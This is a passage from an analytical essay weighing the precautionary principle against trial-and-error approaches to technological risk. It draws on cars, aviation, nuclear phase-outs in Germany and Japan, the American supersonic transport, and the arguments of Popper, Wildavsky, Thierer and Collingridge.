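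The car does better whenever the alternative is slower than about 21 miles an hour, so the answer depends heavily on what the car replaced. This comparison leaves out fares, fuel, the price of the car and pollution. It also leaves out trips that nobody would make without a car, which may be the largest benefit, and it counts all saved time as a gain, though many people used it to live further from work.

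In the American countryside, the car often replaced very little. Gordon describes how farm families tended to live far from a station and could seldom afford the fares, but there were almost three million miles of passable dirt road. With few reservations, he calls the car a godsend for rural America. The gain was smaller in cities, where streetcars carried 14.5 billion passengers in 1917 and were generally cheaper than driving, although the companies that ran them had a reputation for high fares and poor service.

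### Horses killed people too

New products mostly replace older ones, along with their risks, as the lawyer Peter Huber pointed out in a remark quoted in Regulation's *Redistributing Risk* (1985). In cities, the car replaced the horse. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) reports that horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900. Cars killed 344 there in 2003. Morris concludes that the death rate was about 75 per cent higher in 1900, but with the census populations of 3.4 million and 8.1 million, the difference is nearer 40 per cent.

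He also compares against the modern car, which nobody could buy in 1900. The people who gave up horses got the cars of the 1900s and 1920s, which were worse, according to the figures in earlier sections.

| | Horses | Early motor vehicles | Later motor vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths a year per 100,000 people | 5.8 (New York, 1900) | About 18 (United States, 1920s) | 4.3 (New York, 2003) |
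| Deaths a year per 10,000 vehicles | 16.9 (Chicago, 1916) | 21.5 (Britain, 1907) | About 2.5 (Chicago, 1997) |

The comparison is between different places, and a car covers more ground in a year than a cart, so early cars may have been no more dangerous per mile than horses. But it took decades for cars to make the streets safer.

Disease is the stronger argument against the horse. By one estimate, three billion flies a day hatched in the horse manure of American cities in 1900, and Morris cites studies that trace outbreaks of typhoid and infant diarrhoea to surges in flies. Private cars were only partly responsible for ending this. Electric streetcars had already taken over most passenger travel within cities, and horses hauled goods until motor trucks replaced the last carts in the 1920s. A city with streetcars and trucks but few private cars would also have got rid of most of its manure.

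Morris grants that cars may do more damage in total than horses did, because people travel so much more, but he thinks it highly likely that horses did far more damage per mile. Comparing damage per mile is right if the extra miles were worth having, but it is less convincing for miles that people drive only because shops and jobs have moved out of walking distance.

### Airliners and bombers

Civil aviation is the easiest of these cases to defend. Its worst accident, a runway collision between two airliners in 1977, killed 583 people, a figure Wittasek includes in his list of harms. In the 1970s, the worst decade, airliner crashes killed roughly 2,000 people a year. A century at that rate would mean 200,000 deaths, about as many as now occur on the roads in two months. Airlines now carry about five billion passengers a year.

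Military aircraft have killed far more people than airliner crashes have. The American raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945 killed about 100,000 people, roughly the number who would die in fifty years of airliner crashes at the 1970s rate. The bombing of Germany and Japan killed several times that number in total, and bombers have killed many more people in wars since.

These are gross totals too. The First World War killed some nine million soldiers with very little bombing, so a world without aircraft would not have been peaceful, and it is hard to say how many of the people killed by bombs would otherwise have died from shelling or hunger. But if premise 3 is about aircraft as a whole, their benefits have to outweigh the harm from bombing as well as from crashes. They may well do so, but this is much less obvious than it is for airliners alone, which are what people have in mind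 when they mention aircraft.

### Does putting up with a risk mean accepting it?

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a way to avoid pricing lives. He assumed that societies arrive by trial and error at a tolerable balance between a technology's risks and benefits. If so, the accident record shows what people find acceptable. Starr measured an activity's risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure and compared it with the average yearly benefit to each person involved. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”* summarises his best-known finding, that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones.

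The finding fits some everyday behaviour. In *On Markets for Risk*, the philosopher Sagoff noticed that Washington's buses were full of safety warnings, while their passengers did not bother with seat belts in their own cars.

Starr's ratio, by which people accept involuntary risks only a thousandth as large as voluntary ones, fits pedestrian deaths badly. About one person now dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, or every 3 million hours at 30 miles an hour. A thousandth of that risk would be one death in 3 billion hours, or about three deaths a year per million people exposed day and night. Cars kill about 19 American pedestrians a year per million people, and because nobody is near traffic all day, the risk per hour of exposure is even further above Starr's ratio. Either walking beside a road counts as voluntary, or people tolerate much larger involuntary risks than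 the ratio implies.

The deeper objection is that people may tolerate a risk only because they cannot change it, which is different from consenting to it. A man who drives to work because no bus goes there appears in Starr's data as someone who accepts the risk of driving. The method also treats any existing level of risk as acceptable. By that standard, more than 50,000 road deaths a year were acceptable in 1969, yet within a generation Americans had come to want far fewer.

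Votes on the danger of cars are rare. Cincinnati's 1923 vote against speed governors is better evidence that people accepted the danger than an accident rate is, but the children dying in the streets could not vote.

### The people outside the car

Road deaths are unevenly distributed, which totals don't show. In the United States, 6,529 pedestrians and 1,148 cyclists died in 2025, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). Together they made up 21 per cent of road deaths. Worldwide, more than half of the people who die on the roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. Poorer countries have about 60 per cent of the world's vehicles but 92 per cent of its road deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026).

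Some of this danger has moved from one person to another. A heavy car with a tall bonnet may protect the people inside it, but Miner and colleagues cite an American study in which a child hit by an SUV was eight times as likely to die as one hit by an ordinary car. Judged by total deaths, such a car would be an improvement if it saved two passengers and killed one child.

Defenders of the car can reply that nearly everyone shares in its benefits. Most pedestrians also drive or ride in cars, and people who never enter a car still eat food that came by truck. If everyone drives and walks about the same amount, each person imposes about as much risk on others as others impose on them, and all of them might reasonably agree to the arrangement. This argument works well for a typical American adult, whose chance of being killed by traffic while on foot is about one in 50,000 a year. It is weaker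 for a child or someone too old to drive, and weaker still for a villager in a poor country who lives beside a highway and owns no vehicle. It also does not excuse deaths that were easy to prevent, since trucks could slow down near schools and still deliver food.

### No cars, fewer cars or safer cars

Whether it would have been a mistake to forgo the car depends on what would have happened instead. People who use the car as a precedent nearly always imagine a world with no motor vehicles. Such a world would have had no ambulances, buses, trucks or tractors. Farm families would have stayed isolated, and horses would have gone on spreading disease and killing people. If horse traffic everywhere were as deadly as New York's in 1900, accidents alone would kill about 480,000 people a year, some 40 per cent of the number now killed in road accidents. If that world is the alternative, premise 3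 is very probably true, even counting the 60 to 80 million deaths that motor vehicles have caused.

The harm cars did is harder to justify if the alternative is a world with fewer cars, which kept trucks, ambulances and the farmer's Model T but left most city travel to streetcars and trains. People in Britain drive about half as many miles per person as Americans do without being cut off from the world, which gives some idea of how much less Americans could have driven. If Americans halved their driving and each mile stayed as dangerous as it is now, about 18,000 fewer of them would die each year. They would lose some trips that mattered to them, and many would find it hard to manage because American cities are now so spread out. This would have been much less of a problem in 1920, when the streetcars were still running.

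Premise 3 gives no reason to prefer what happened to a world with the same cars and earlier safety rules. American vehicle safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, according to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. The agency puts the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion. It is judging its own rules, but even if it overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still exceed the costs.

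More than 750,000 Americans died on the roads in the twenty years before the first of those standards. If similar rules had come in twenty years sooner and prevented only one death in ten, about 75,000 of those people would have lived. Lap belts needed no new science, since pilots had worn them from before the First World War. Requiring cars to have belts would not have been enough, because people have to wear them. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that belts saved 403,000 lives between 1975 and 2019 and would have saved another 390,000 if everyone had worn one.

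The case for lower speed limits is less clear, because they make cars less useful. On the earlier figures, slowing a car from 30 to 25 miles an hour costs 20 cents a mile in lost time, so the lower limit would have to prevent nearly half of the average crash harm to be worth it. It might well do so on a street full of children, but probably not on an empty road. With seat belts, people in the 1950s could have made all the same journeys at the same speed, and fewer of them would have died.

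## What happened where nuclear power and supersonic flight were given up?

Several countries have given up nuclear power, and the United States abandoned its supersonic airliner in 1971. Economists can use electricity records, prices and death registers to estimate the money and lives lost through some of these decisions.

Austria went furthest in giving up nuclear power. It had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when voters narrowly rejected nuclear power in November 1978. The reactor never ran, and a coal-fired station was built nearby.

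Most of the evidence comes from places that closed reactors after running them for years. Closing a working reactor costs more than never building one, because construction is the expensive part of nuclear power and has already been paid for. Studies of closures therefore tend to overstate the cost of refusing nuclear power at the start.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany had 17 working reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It shut eight of them almost at once and the last three in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied the ten reactors that had closed by 2017. They trained a computer model on hourly data on demand, weather, fuel prices and each power station's output, then used it to predict what each station would have produced with and without the closures.

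The closures reduced Germany's nuclear generation by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, extra net imports 10 and gas 8. The additional air pollution killed an estimated 1,100 people a year. The total cost was an estimated $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion was the value of the lives lost. Most of the rest was climate damage and more expensive generation. The estimated benefit of fewer accidents and less waste was only $0.2 billion a year.

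The value of the lives lost is the least certain part of the cost. When the economists used readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, their estimate halved to $4.3 billion, though this method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a fossil-fuel station. The journal version of the paper (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

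Germany's phase-out should be compared with what would have happened had the reactors stayed open, when new wind and solar power could have replaced coal. Its defenders can correctly point out that German coal stations produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity more than doubled, but that is a comparison with the past. A better defence is that the phase-out itself encouraged people to build renewables. Jarvis and his colleagues tested this by crediting it with an extra 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2020, which lowered the cost only to $10.4 billion. Someone who thinks Germany's whole energy transition depended on the promise to close the reactors would credit it with much more, and that belief can't be tested with a model of power stations.

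The phase-out might still have been worthwhile as insurance against a disaster. The economists worked out how likely the disaster would have to be:

1. Without the phase-out, the reactors would have closed about ten years later, in 2032. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out costs about $250 billion between 2011 and then.
2. A high estimate of the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion.
3. The phase-out breaks even if the chance of such an accident in Germany over those 21 years was 250 ÷ 750, or one in three.

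With the lowest revised cost, €3 billion a year, the break-even chance is nearer one in ten. Wheatley and his colleagues' more pessimistic estimate was a 50 per cent chance of another Fukushima somewhere in the world within 60 years. Germany had under 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years is about 1 per cent. An official who counted harm double, like the one in the earlier example, would still have kept the reactors open, and would have had to count it about tenfold to justify closing them.

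In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people find a nuclear accident easy to picture, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal station. Many Germans also remembered Chernobyl.

### Winter deaths in Japan

Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months of the accident at Fukushima. Utilities burned imported fuel instead, and household electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines whether people died because they heated their homes less.

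Electricity prices rose at different times in different regions, and by much more where utilities had relied heavily on reactors. The increase was 38 per cent around Tokyo but only 15 per cent in the Chugoku region, which had got 3 per cent of its power from reactors. Most Japanese homes use electric heating, so the increases made them more expensive to heat. The economists compared monthly deaths in 21 cities between 2007 and 2014, and found that very cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive. They attribute at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. These cities have 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean over 4,500 deaths.

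Sunstein had argued that precautions can kill people by making them poorer, but the figures he cited were rough averages for regulation in general. Neidell and his colleagues measured the effect of one precaution and explained how it happened. Their estimate leaves out any deaths caused by smoke from burning the extra fuel.

The paper compares the 4,500 deaths with a projection that radiation from Fukushima would kill 130 people. This leaves out more than 2,300 deaths that officials link to the hardships of the disaster. It is also the wrong comparison, because closing reactors elsewhere in Japan could not save anybody at Fukushima. The deaths should be weighed against the harm from future accidents that the shutdown prevented. Japan had just discovered that its sea walls were too low, so it had some reason to stop and check. It had less reason to keep nearly all its reactors idle for years,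 or to let old people bear the cost through their heating bills.

### The Tennessee Valley

In a smaller case, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the American government, shut all five of its working reactors in 1985, at Browns Ferry in Alabama and Sequoyah in Tennessee. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) found that coal replaced the lost electricity almost unit for unit. Severnini compared babies born in the 18 months before and after the shutdown, both in counties where coal stations raised their output and in counties where they did not. Near the Paradise plant in Kentucky, which raised its output by about 27 per cent, babies were about 5 per cent lighter after the shutdown, or roughly 134 grams (Science News, *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*). Babies born near coal stations that had not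 changed their output were no lighter.

Severnini attributes the shutdown partly to closer inspections after Three Mile Island, but the reactors also had serious faults. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years. At Sequoyah, a contractor hired by the company found that operators might be unable to shut the reactors down safely in an accident. Closing them may well have been right, but regulators could still have asked what would replace them, and the air near Paradise was within the legal limits of the time.

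### How many lives has nuclear power saved?

Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated in 2013 that reactors had prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution. They multiplied the electricity that reactors produced between 1971 and 2009 by the number of deaths per unit of electricity from fossil fuels. They put the deaths caused by nuclear power over the same period at 4,900, according to Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013).

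How many deaths reactors prevented depends on the fuel they replaced. The economist Anil Markandya and the epidemiologist Paul Wilkinson published the best-known European death rates for electricity generation in 2007, and the website Our World in Data has compiled similar rates for wind and solar power. The right-hand column multiplies each rate by 8 terawatt-hours, about what a large reactor produces in a year.

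| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths a year for one large reactor's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | About 25 | About 200 |
| Gas | About 3 | About 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | Fewer than 1 |
| Wind or solar | 0.02 to 0.04 | Fewer than 1 |

Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have supplied nearly all the electricity that nuclear power generated. If gas had supplied it instead, their estimate of 1.84 million deaths prevented would fall to about a tenth of that. Their forecast for the years to 2050 also depends on which fossil fuel nuclear power replaces, and ranges from 420,000 to 7.04 million deaths prevented, according to *Nuclear Energy Has Prevented 1.8 Million Air Pollution Deaths, Says Report* (Dalton, 2013). The death rate for coal is uncertain too, since some power stations are much dirtier than others, and World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*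 reports an upper estimate for the past of over 7.5 million.

Replying to a critique by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and several colleagues, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) denied in their *Response to comment* that they had assumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels. For most of the period they studied, though, fossil fuels were the likely substitute for nuclear power. Wind and solar power were expensive and supplied little electricity before 2000, and a country that turned down a reactor in 1975 was choosing mostly between coal, oil and gas.

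World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study* reports that MIT researchers modelled the closure of every American reactor and found that pollution from the replacement fossil fuels would kill 5,200 more people in a single year. When they assumed a grid with much more renewable power by 2030, the number fell to about 260. A phase-out can therefore cause thousands of deaths if it comes before clean replacements are ready, but may cause few if it waits for them. This means the same ban could fail Steel's consistency test now and pass it twenty years later.

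None of these estimates includes the risk of nuclear weapons. A civilian nuclear programme can help a country make a bomb, because it trains engineers and can give the government a reason to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. If the worldwide spread of nuclear power raised the chance of a war that would kill 50 million people by 4 percentage points, the expected loss would be 2 million lives, more than the 1.84 million saved. The true figure is unknown and could be close to zero, since most countries that built bombs did so through military programmes. The risk is also a weak argument for closing reactors in Germany, which had run them for decades without making a bomb.

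The table may also understate the risk of rare disasters, because its nuclear death rate comes largely from past accidents, which may not include the worst possible one. Hydropower's average death rate, for example, depends heavily on one disaster in 1975, when the Banqiao dam and others failed in China and tens of thousands of people died. Even so, reactors worldwide, which produce about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, would have to cause over 65,000 deaths every year to match coal's death rate.

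### The reactors nobody built

Far more reactors went unbuilt than closed early, and the reasons are harder to establish. A preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), blames the 1986 Chernobyl accident and the coal, oil and gas interests that took advantage of it. Makarin, Qian and Wang compared the growth in the number of reactors before and after 1986 in 34 countries that have had nuclear power. Growth fell by about 0.3 reactors per country per year, which over 38 years comes to 389 missing reactors (0.301 × 34 × 38). Satellite data suggested that the air in the nearest city became cleaner once a nuclear plant opened. From this they calculated that each missing plant had led to the loss of about 816,000 years of life, or 318 million years in all.

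That total is almost certainly much too high. If a death from air pollution takes away about ten years of life, 318 million years is over 30 million deaths, about 17 times as many as Kharecha and Hansen estimate that all the world's reactors prevented over nearly four decades. One reason may be that the benefit is for a whole plant, which often has several reactors, while the 389 are single reactors. Makarin and his colleagues warn readers not to take the figure literally, and they do not estimate the meltdowns that the missing reactors might have caused.

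The timing also suggests that Chernobyl was not the only cause of the decline. A reactor takes at least five years to build and often ten, so the number that opened in 1987 depended mostly on how many had been ordered in the 1970s. American utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors even before the Three Mile Island accident, which happened seven years before Chernobyl. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than the utilities had planned for, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a ten-year project. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) likewise treats Chernobyl as only one factor in the decline.

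The evidence on lobbying is more convincing. After Chernobyl, fossil fuel companies' donations to American election campaigns rose relative to other firms'. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially on close votes. In Britain, Members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions made more speeches against nuclear power but did not speak more about health in general. So at least some of the opposition had little to do with precaution. The same research found that countries that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running longer, and older reactors have more safety incidents. Stopping construction for fear of accidents may therefore have left people relying on the designs most likely to have them.

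Cost probably stopped more reactors than fear did, at least in the United States. Two reactors in Georgia, the first in decades that Americans had both started and finished, had a budget of $14 billion but cost about $35 billion by the time the second opened in 2024. Supporters of nuclear power reply that fear caused the cost, because protesters and regulators kept changing the requirements for plants already under construction. There is some evidence for this. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not.

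But France has had little of that opposition, and its newest reactor, at Flamanville in Normandy, opened 12 years late at four times its original budget. Chinese companies finish reactors in about five years, so high costs are not inevitable. Builders seem to do best when they repeat one design without long gaps, and a country that stops building for any reason loses that advantage. Where new reactors are this expensive, a country that refuses them gives up much less than Germany did when it closed reactors it had already paid for.

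### The supersonic airliner

The American supersonic transport was a government-funded plan for a Boeing airliner that would fly at more than twice the speed of sound. An aircraft at that speed creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the government tested how the public would react by flying military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, with up to eight booms a day. By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

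Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, after spending about $1 billion. Opponents had complained of the cost and the noise, and some scientists had warned of damage to the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In April 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in the United States.

The ozone forecasts changed repeatedly. When Congress voted, the concern was water vapour from the engines. That August the chemist Harold Johnston published a calculation that nitrogen oxides were a far greater threat, and that 500 such aircraft might destroy about half the ozone layer. His forecast came too late to have caused the cancellation. In the late 1970s chemists remeasured a key reaction and found it much faster than they had thought. For a few years the models then predicted that the aircraft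 would slightly increase ozone, until further corrections turned the prediction back into a loss. In 1999 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that 1,000 supersonic airliners with much cleaner engines would thin the ozone layer by about 1 per cent. The danger was real, but Johnston's estimate was far too high for any fleet that airlines were likely to buy.

Britain and France went ahead with their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, which gives some idea of what Americans missed. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. Only the two national airlines bought it, 14 aircraft in all, and taxpayers never recovered the cost of developing it. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year. Americans therefore seem to have lost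 little by giving up the supersonic transport, and may have saved money. The comparison is imperfect because the American ban also closed many of the routes on which Concorde might have earned a profit.

The 1973 ban is harder to defend than the 1971 vote. It limited speed, although the harm came from noise. Quiet supersonic flight would still have been illegal, so companies had little reason to develop it. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with limits on noise. The executive order could not lift the ban by itself, because the FAA has to amend its own regulations. The order set a deadline of June 2027 for the final noise standards. Boom Supersonic had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound that January without an audible boom reaching the ground, but no airline flies a supersonic aircraft today.

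### Can a country change its mind?

Several governments have recently reversed decisions against nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025, 22 years after passing it. The next month, the World Bank agreed to end its long refusal to fund nuclear projects. In January 2026, the company that owns the wrecked Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast. It was the fifteenth to restart of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor two days after the Belgian vote.

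Changing the law was easier than keeping reactors open or restarting them. Belgium shut two more reactors within seven months of repealing its phase-out, because their owner had spent years preparing to close them. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has called his country's exit a serious strategic mistake, but demolition crews had already blown up the cooling towers of three of its plants. Japan could restart reactors because their owners had spent heavily to keep them in working order and had added protection against tsunamis. In the United States, the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan bought it to dismantle it, then decided to repair it instead. Regulators cleared it to return to service in August 2025, three years after it had closed, and the government lent up to $1.5 billion for the work.

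Closing a reactor is fairly easy to reverse if somebody maintains it and keeps its staff, but almost impossible to reverse once demolition starts. Keeping a plant in reserve costs money, but it lets a government that expects to learn more reopen the plant later. Starting again from nothing is also possible, though slow and expensive, as the builders in Georgia found. Restoring nuclear power would not undo the deaths from coal smoke in the meantime.

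Countries that return to nuclear power after giving it up also depend on those that kept building reactors. GZERO Media (2026) notes that nuclear capacity worldwide kept growing after Chernobyl, though more slowly. Belgium or Italy can buy a reactor today from France, South Korea or the United States, whose engineers have built one recently. Airlines that want supersonic aircraft have no comparable supplier, because nobody replaced Concorde when it retired.

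## What is the case for dealing with risks as they arise?

The engineers who kept building reactors after Chernobyl made mistakes and learned from them. People who would rather deal with risks as they arise think that most safety comes about in this way. They give three reasons for letting a new technology go ahead:

- Nobody can know most of its harms beforehand.
- People learn to make a technology safe by using it.
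- Innovation makes societies richer, and richer societies can afford more safety.

Each reason could be true without the others. Someone might trust early forecasts, for example, and still think that engineers learn most from real use.

### Nobody can know the harms beforehand

Defenders of trial and error owe a lot to the philosopher Karl Popper, although he wrote about political reform rather than technology. In a 1940 lecture that the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, Popper contrasted reformers who redesign a whole society with "piecemeal" reformers, who change one institution at a time. If a new insurance scheme goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can adjust the scheme. A plan for a whole society affects everyone at once, and powerful interests come to depend on its success, which makes its mistakes hard to admit.

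Popper distrusted large plans because he thought nobody could foresee their effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarizes his argument that nobody can predict a society's future, because it depends partly on what people will know, and nobody can know today what people will discover later. This is convincing for anything that depends on future discoveries, but many risks don't. A forecaster in 1900 needed no new science to see that cars would kill pedestrians.

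The physicist David Deutsch took Popper's idea further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can solve any problem the laws of nature allow them to solve if they create the right knowledge, which they cannot have in advance. Forecasts of disaster therefore tend to leave out solutions nobody has invented yet. A student friend of his once expected colour television to die out because the world would run short of europium, an element the screens needed. Colour television survived, and manufacturers have since replaced that kind of screen. Deutsch calls the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism".

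He claims that people can solve their problems, but that doesn't mean they will solve them in time. Engineers, for example, had built working airbags decades before the United States required them in all new cars.

People who cannot foresee a technology's harms cannot foresee all its benefits either, so ignorance alone is no reason to go ahead. It becomes a reason if they can stop early. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, so its expected value is zero. If people can give it up after losing only 10 when it proves harmful, the expected value rises to 50 − 5 = 45. This increase, called option value, comes entirely from being able to stop early. If the technology does all its harm before anyone notices, the expected value is still zero.

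The OECD makes a similar point by imagining a regulator deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. A regulator with today's science might refuse because of global warming. A real official in the early 1800s could not have foreseen the warming or the enormous gains in wealth and freedom that followed industrialisation. The OECD suggests that such an official could have allowed small trials and reviewed the effects regularly, so uncertainty about the future can be a reason to attach conditions as well as to give permission.

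### Learning from use

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), gave the fullest defence of trial and error. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his opening contrast between "trial and error, and trial without error". Under trial without error, nobody may try anything until they can show it will do no harm. Wildavsky thought this would make people less safe, because they could not learn from the trials it prevented.

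Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with danger, which he called anticipation and resilience. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with his son Adam, explains what each one needs. To anticipate a harm, officials have to know what it will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it, needs general resources such as money, knowledge, energy and capable organisations, which people can use against problems they did not expect. At Fukushima, for example, a higher sea wall would have helped only if engineers had guessed the height of the wave. Spare pumps and generators, stored somewhere safe, could have helped no matter what had knocked out the cooling.

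Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky wrote to the journal *American Scientist* to defend an article in which he had argued that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) replied that accidents show that risk is part of life. That reply is too easy, because he could have given it after any accident, however bad. A better reply would have been that the accident was small enough to learn from, since the containment building held and nobody died of radiation sickness.

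Wildavsky did not think resilience was always enough. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) reserves anticipation for difficulties "from which we could not recover", and his *Searching for Safety* accepts that societies should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

People can also learn before a technology is in general use. Popper's example was an engineer who builds a model of a new engine and adjusts it many times before anyone manufactures the engine. The engineer can plan a complicated machine because earlier engineers made the mistakes. Crash tests and trial runs are also trial and error, so a rule that requires them does not stop people from learning.

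Knowledge gained from use can also arrive late. The OECD cites a European Environment Agency warning that by the time evidence of harm is clear, the maker has often changed the product and can claim that the new version is safe. In most of the agency's historical cases, the harm had spread well beyond what people first noticed.

### Wealth and safety

Wildavsky and Wildavsky write that "a little richer is a lot safer". They quote Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

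The estimate is less surprising given how few deaths workplace accidents cause. In their table, about 3 in 100,000 manufacturing workers die in accidents at work each year. An American man of 45 has roughly a 400 in 100,000 chance of dying within a year, so preventing every fatal accident at work would reduce his risk by less than 1 per cent. A pay rise could plausibly reduce it by as much. But part of the link between income and health exists because sick people earn less.

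The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* draws a practical test from Wildavsky's work: a safety rule must save more people than it kills by making people poorer. The winter deaths that followed Japan's reactor shutdown show that safety measures can kill in this way.

Wealth makes safety affordable, but people still have to choose to spend money on it. Americans are richer than the British but about four times as likely to die on the road, and driving about twice as far explains only part of the difference. The argument that wealth makes safety affordable supports anything that makes people richer, so it favours a dangerous technology only if it adds more to wealth than other uses of the same money. Concorde, for instance, did not earn back what taxpayers spent on it.

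### More and Thierer on who has to prove what

Max More, a philosopher who wants people to use technology to improve their bodies and minds, turned these arguments into rules for governments. In 2004 he proposed the proactionary principle as an answer to the precautionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable, perhaps critical, to humanity. Under it, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should rely on the available science instead of popular fears, count the benefits that the restriction would prevent, and keep the restriction in proportion to the danger.

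Much of this resembles the European Commission's guidelines on precaution. The main difference is that More always puts the burden of proof on those who want the restriction. That matters most when the evidence is weak, because the side that has to prove its case then loses.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defended a similar default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems if they appear. He would rely on lawsuits, insurance and existing consumer law before writing new rules, but he accepts precaution against harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

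Thierer's main example is the internet, which American governments in the 1990s let companies build on without seeking permission. The example favours his argument, because a company can change a website overnight and early websites could not kill many people. Builders of nuclear plants, by contrast, needed licences, and Congress capped their liability for accidents in 1957. Lawsuits could not have served the purpose Thierer gives them, because a large enough accident would have cost more than any power company could pay.

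### Collingridge's dilemma

Regulators who wait for evidence may wait too long. Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In a technology's early stages, when people could control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

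How much people know about a technology's risks and how hard it is to change course are both matters of degree. In Britain around 1908, people knew about the deaths cars caused while there were still few enough cars to change course fairly easily.

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that are easy to correct, rather than to forecast better or forbid more. With such technologies, people discover mistakes soon and can fix them at little cost. They can often judge whether a technology is easy to correct without knowing what will go wrong. It is a warning sign if a technology takes a long time to build, comes in large units, ties up a lot of capital or depends on special infrastructure. Collingridge found these signs in high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes, the American space shuttle and nuclear power.

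Collingridge's advice therefore applies differently to the three precedents. A car maker can correct a fault in next year's model, and an airline can ground one type of aircraft and fly another. A reactor may take ten years to build and is meant to run for decades, so by the time a country discovers a design mistake, it has already spent most of the money. In Collingridge's view, the case for trial and error is therefore a case against large reactors. It is also a case against rebuilding a city around the car, although one car on a country road was the kind of small experiment Popper had in mind.

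Large plants can produce more cheaply than small ones once they are running, and reactor builders do best when they repeat one design, although this also repeats its faults. Collingridge accepted that societies would sometimes have to give up these savings to stay flexible.

He also differed from Thierer on who should be in charge. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought that learning by trial and error needs cooperation between groups that share power, "each having a veto". They criticise him for not explaining how to decide who is affected or how to give those people real influence. Pedestrians in the 1920s, for example, would have needed to be recognised as affected and given real influence.

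### Self-driving cars

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a forecast of the harm from delaying self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, two RAND researchers, compared selling the cars as soon as they were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect.

| | Release early | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
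| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Self-driving cars cover 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

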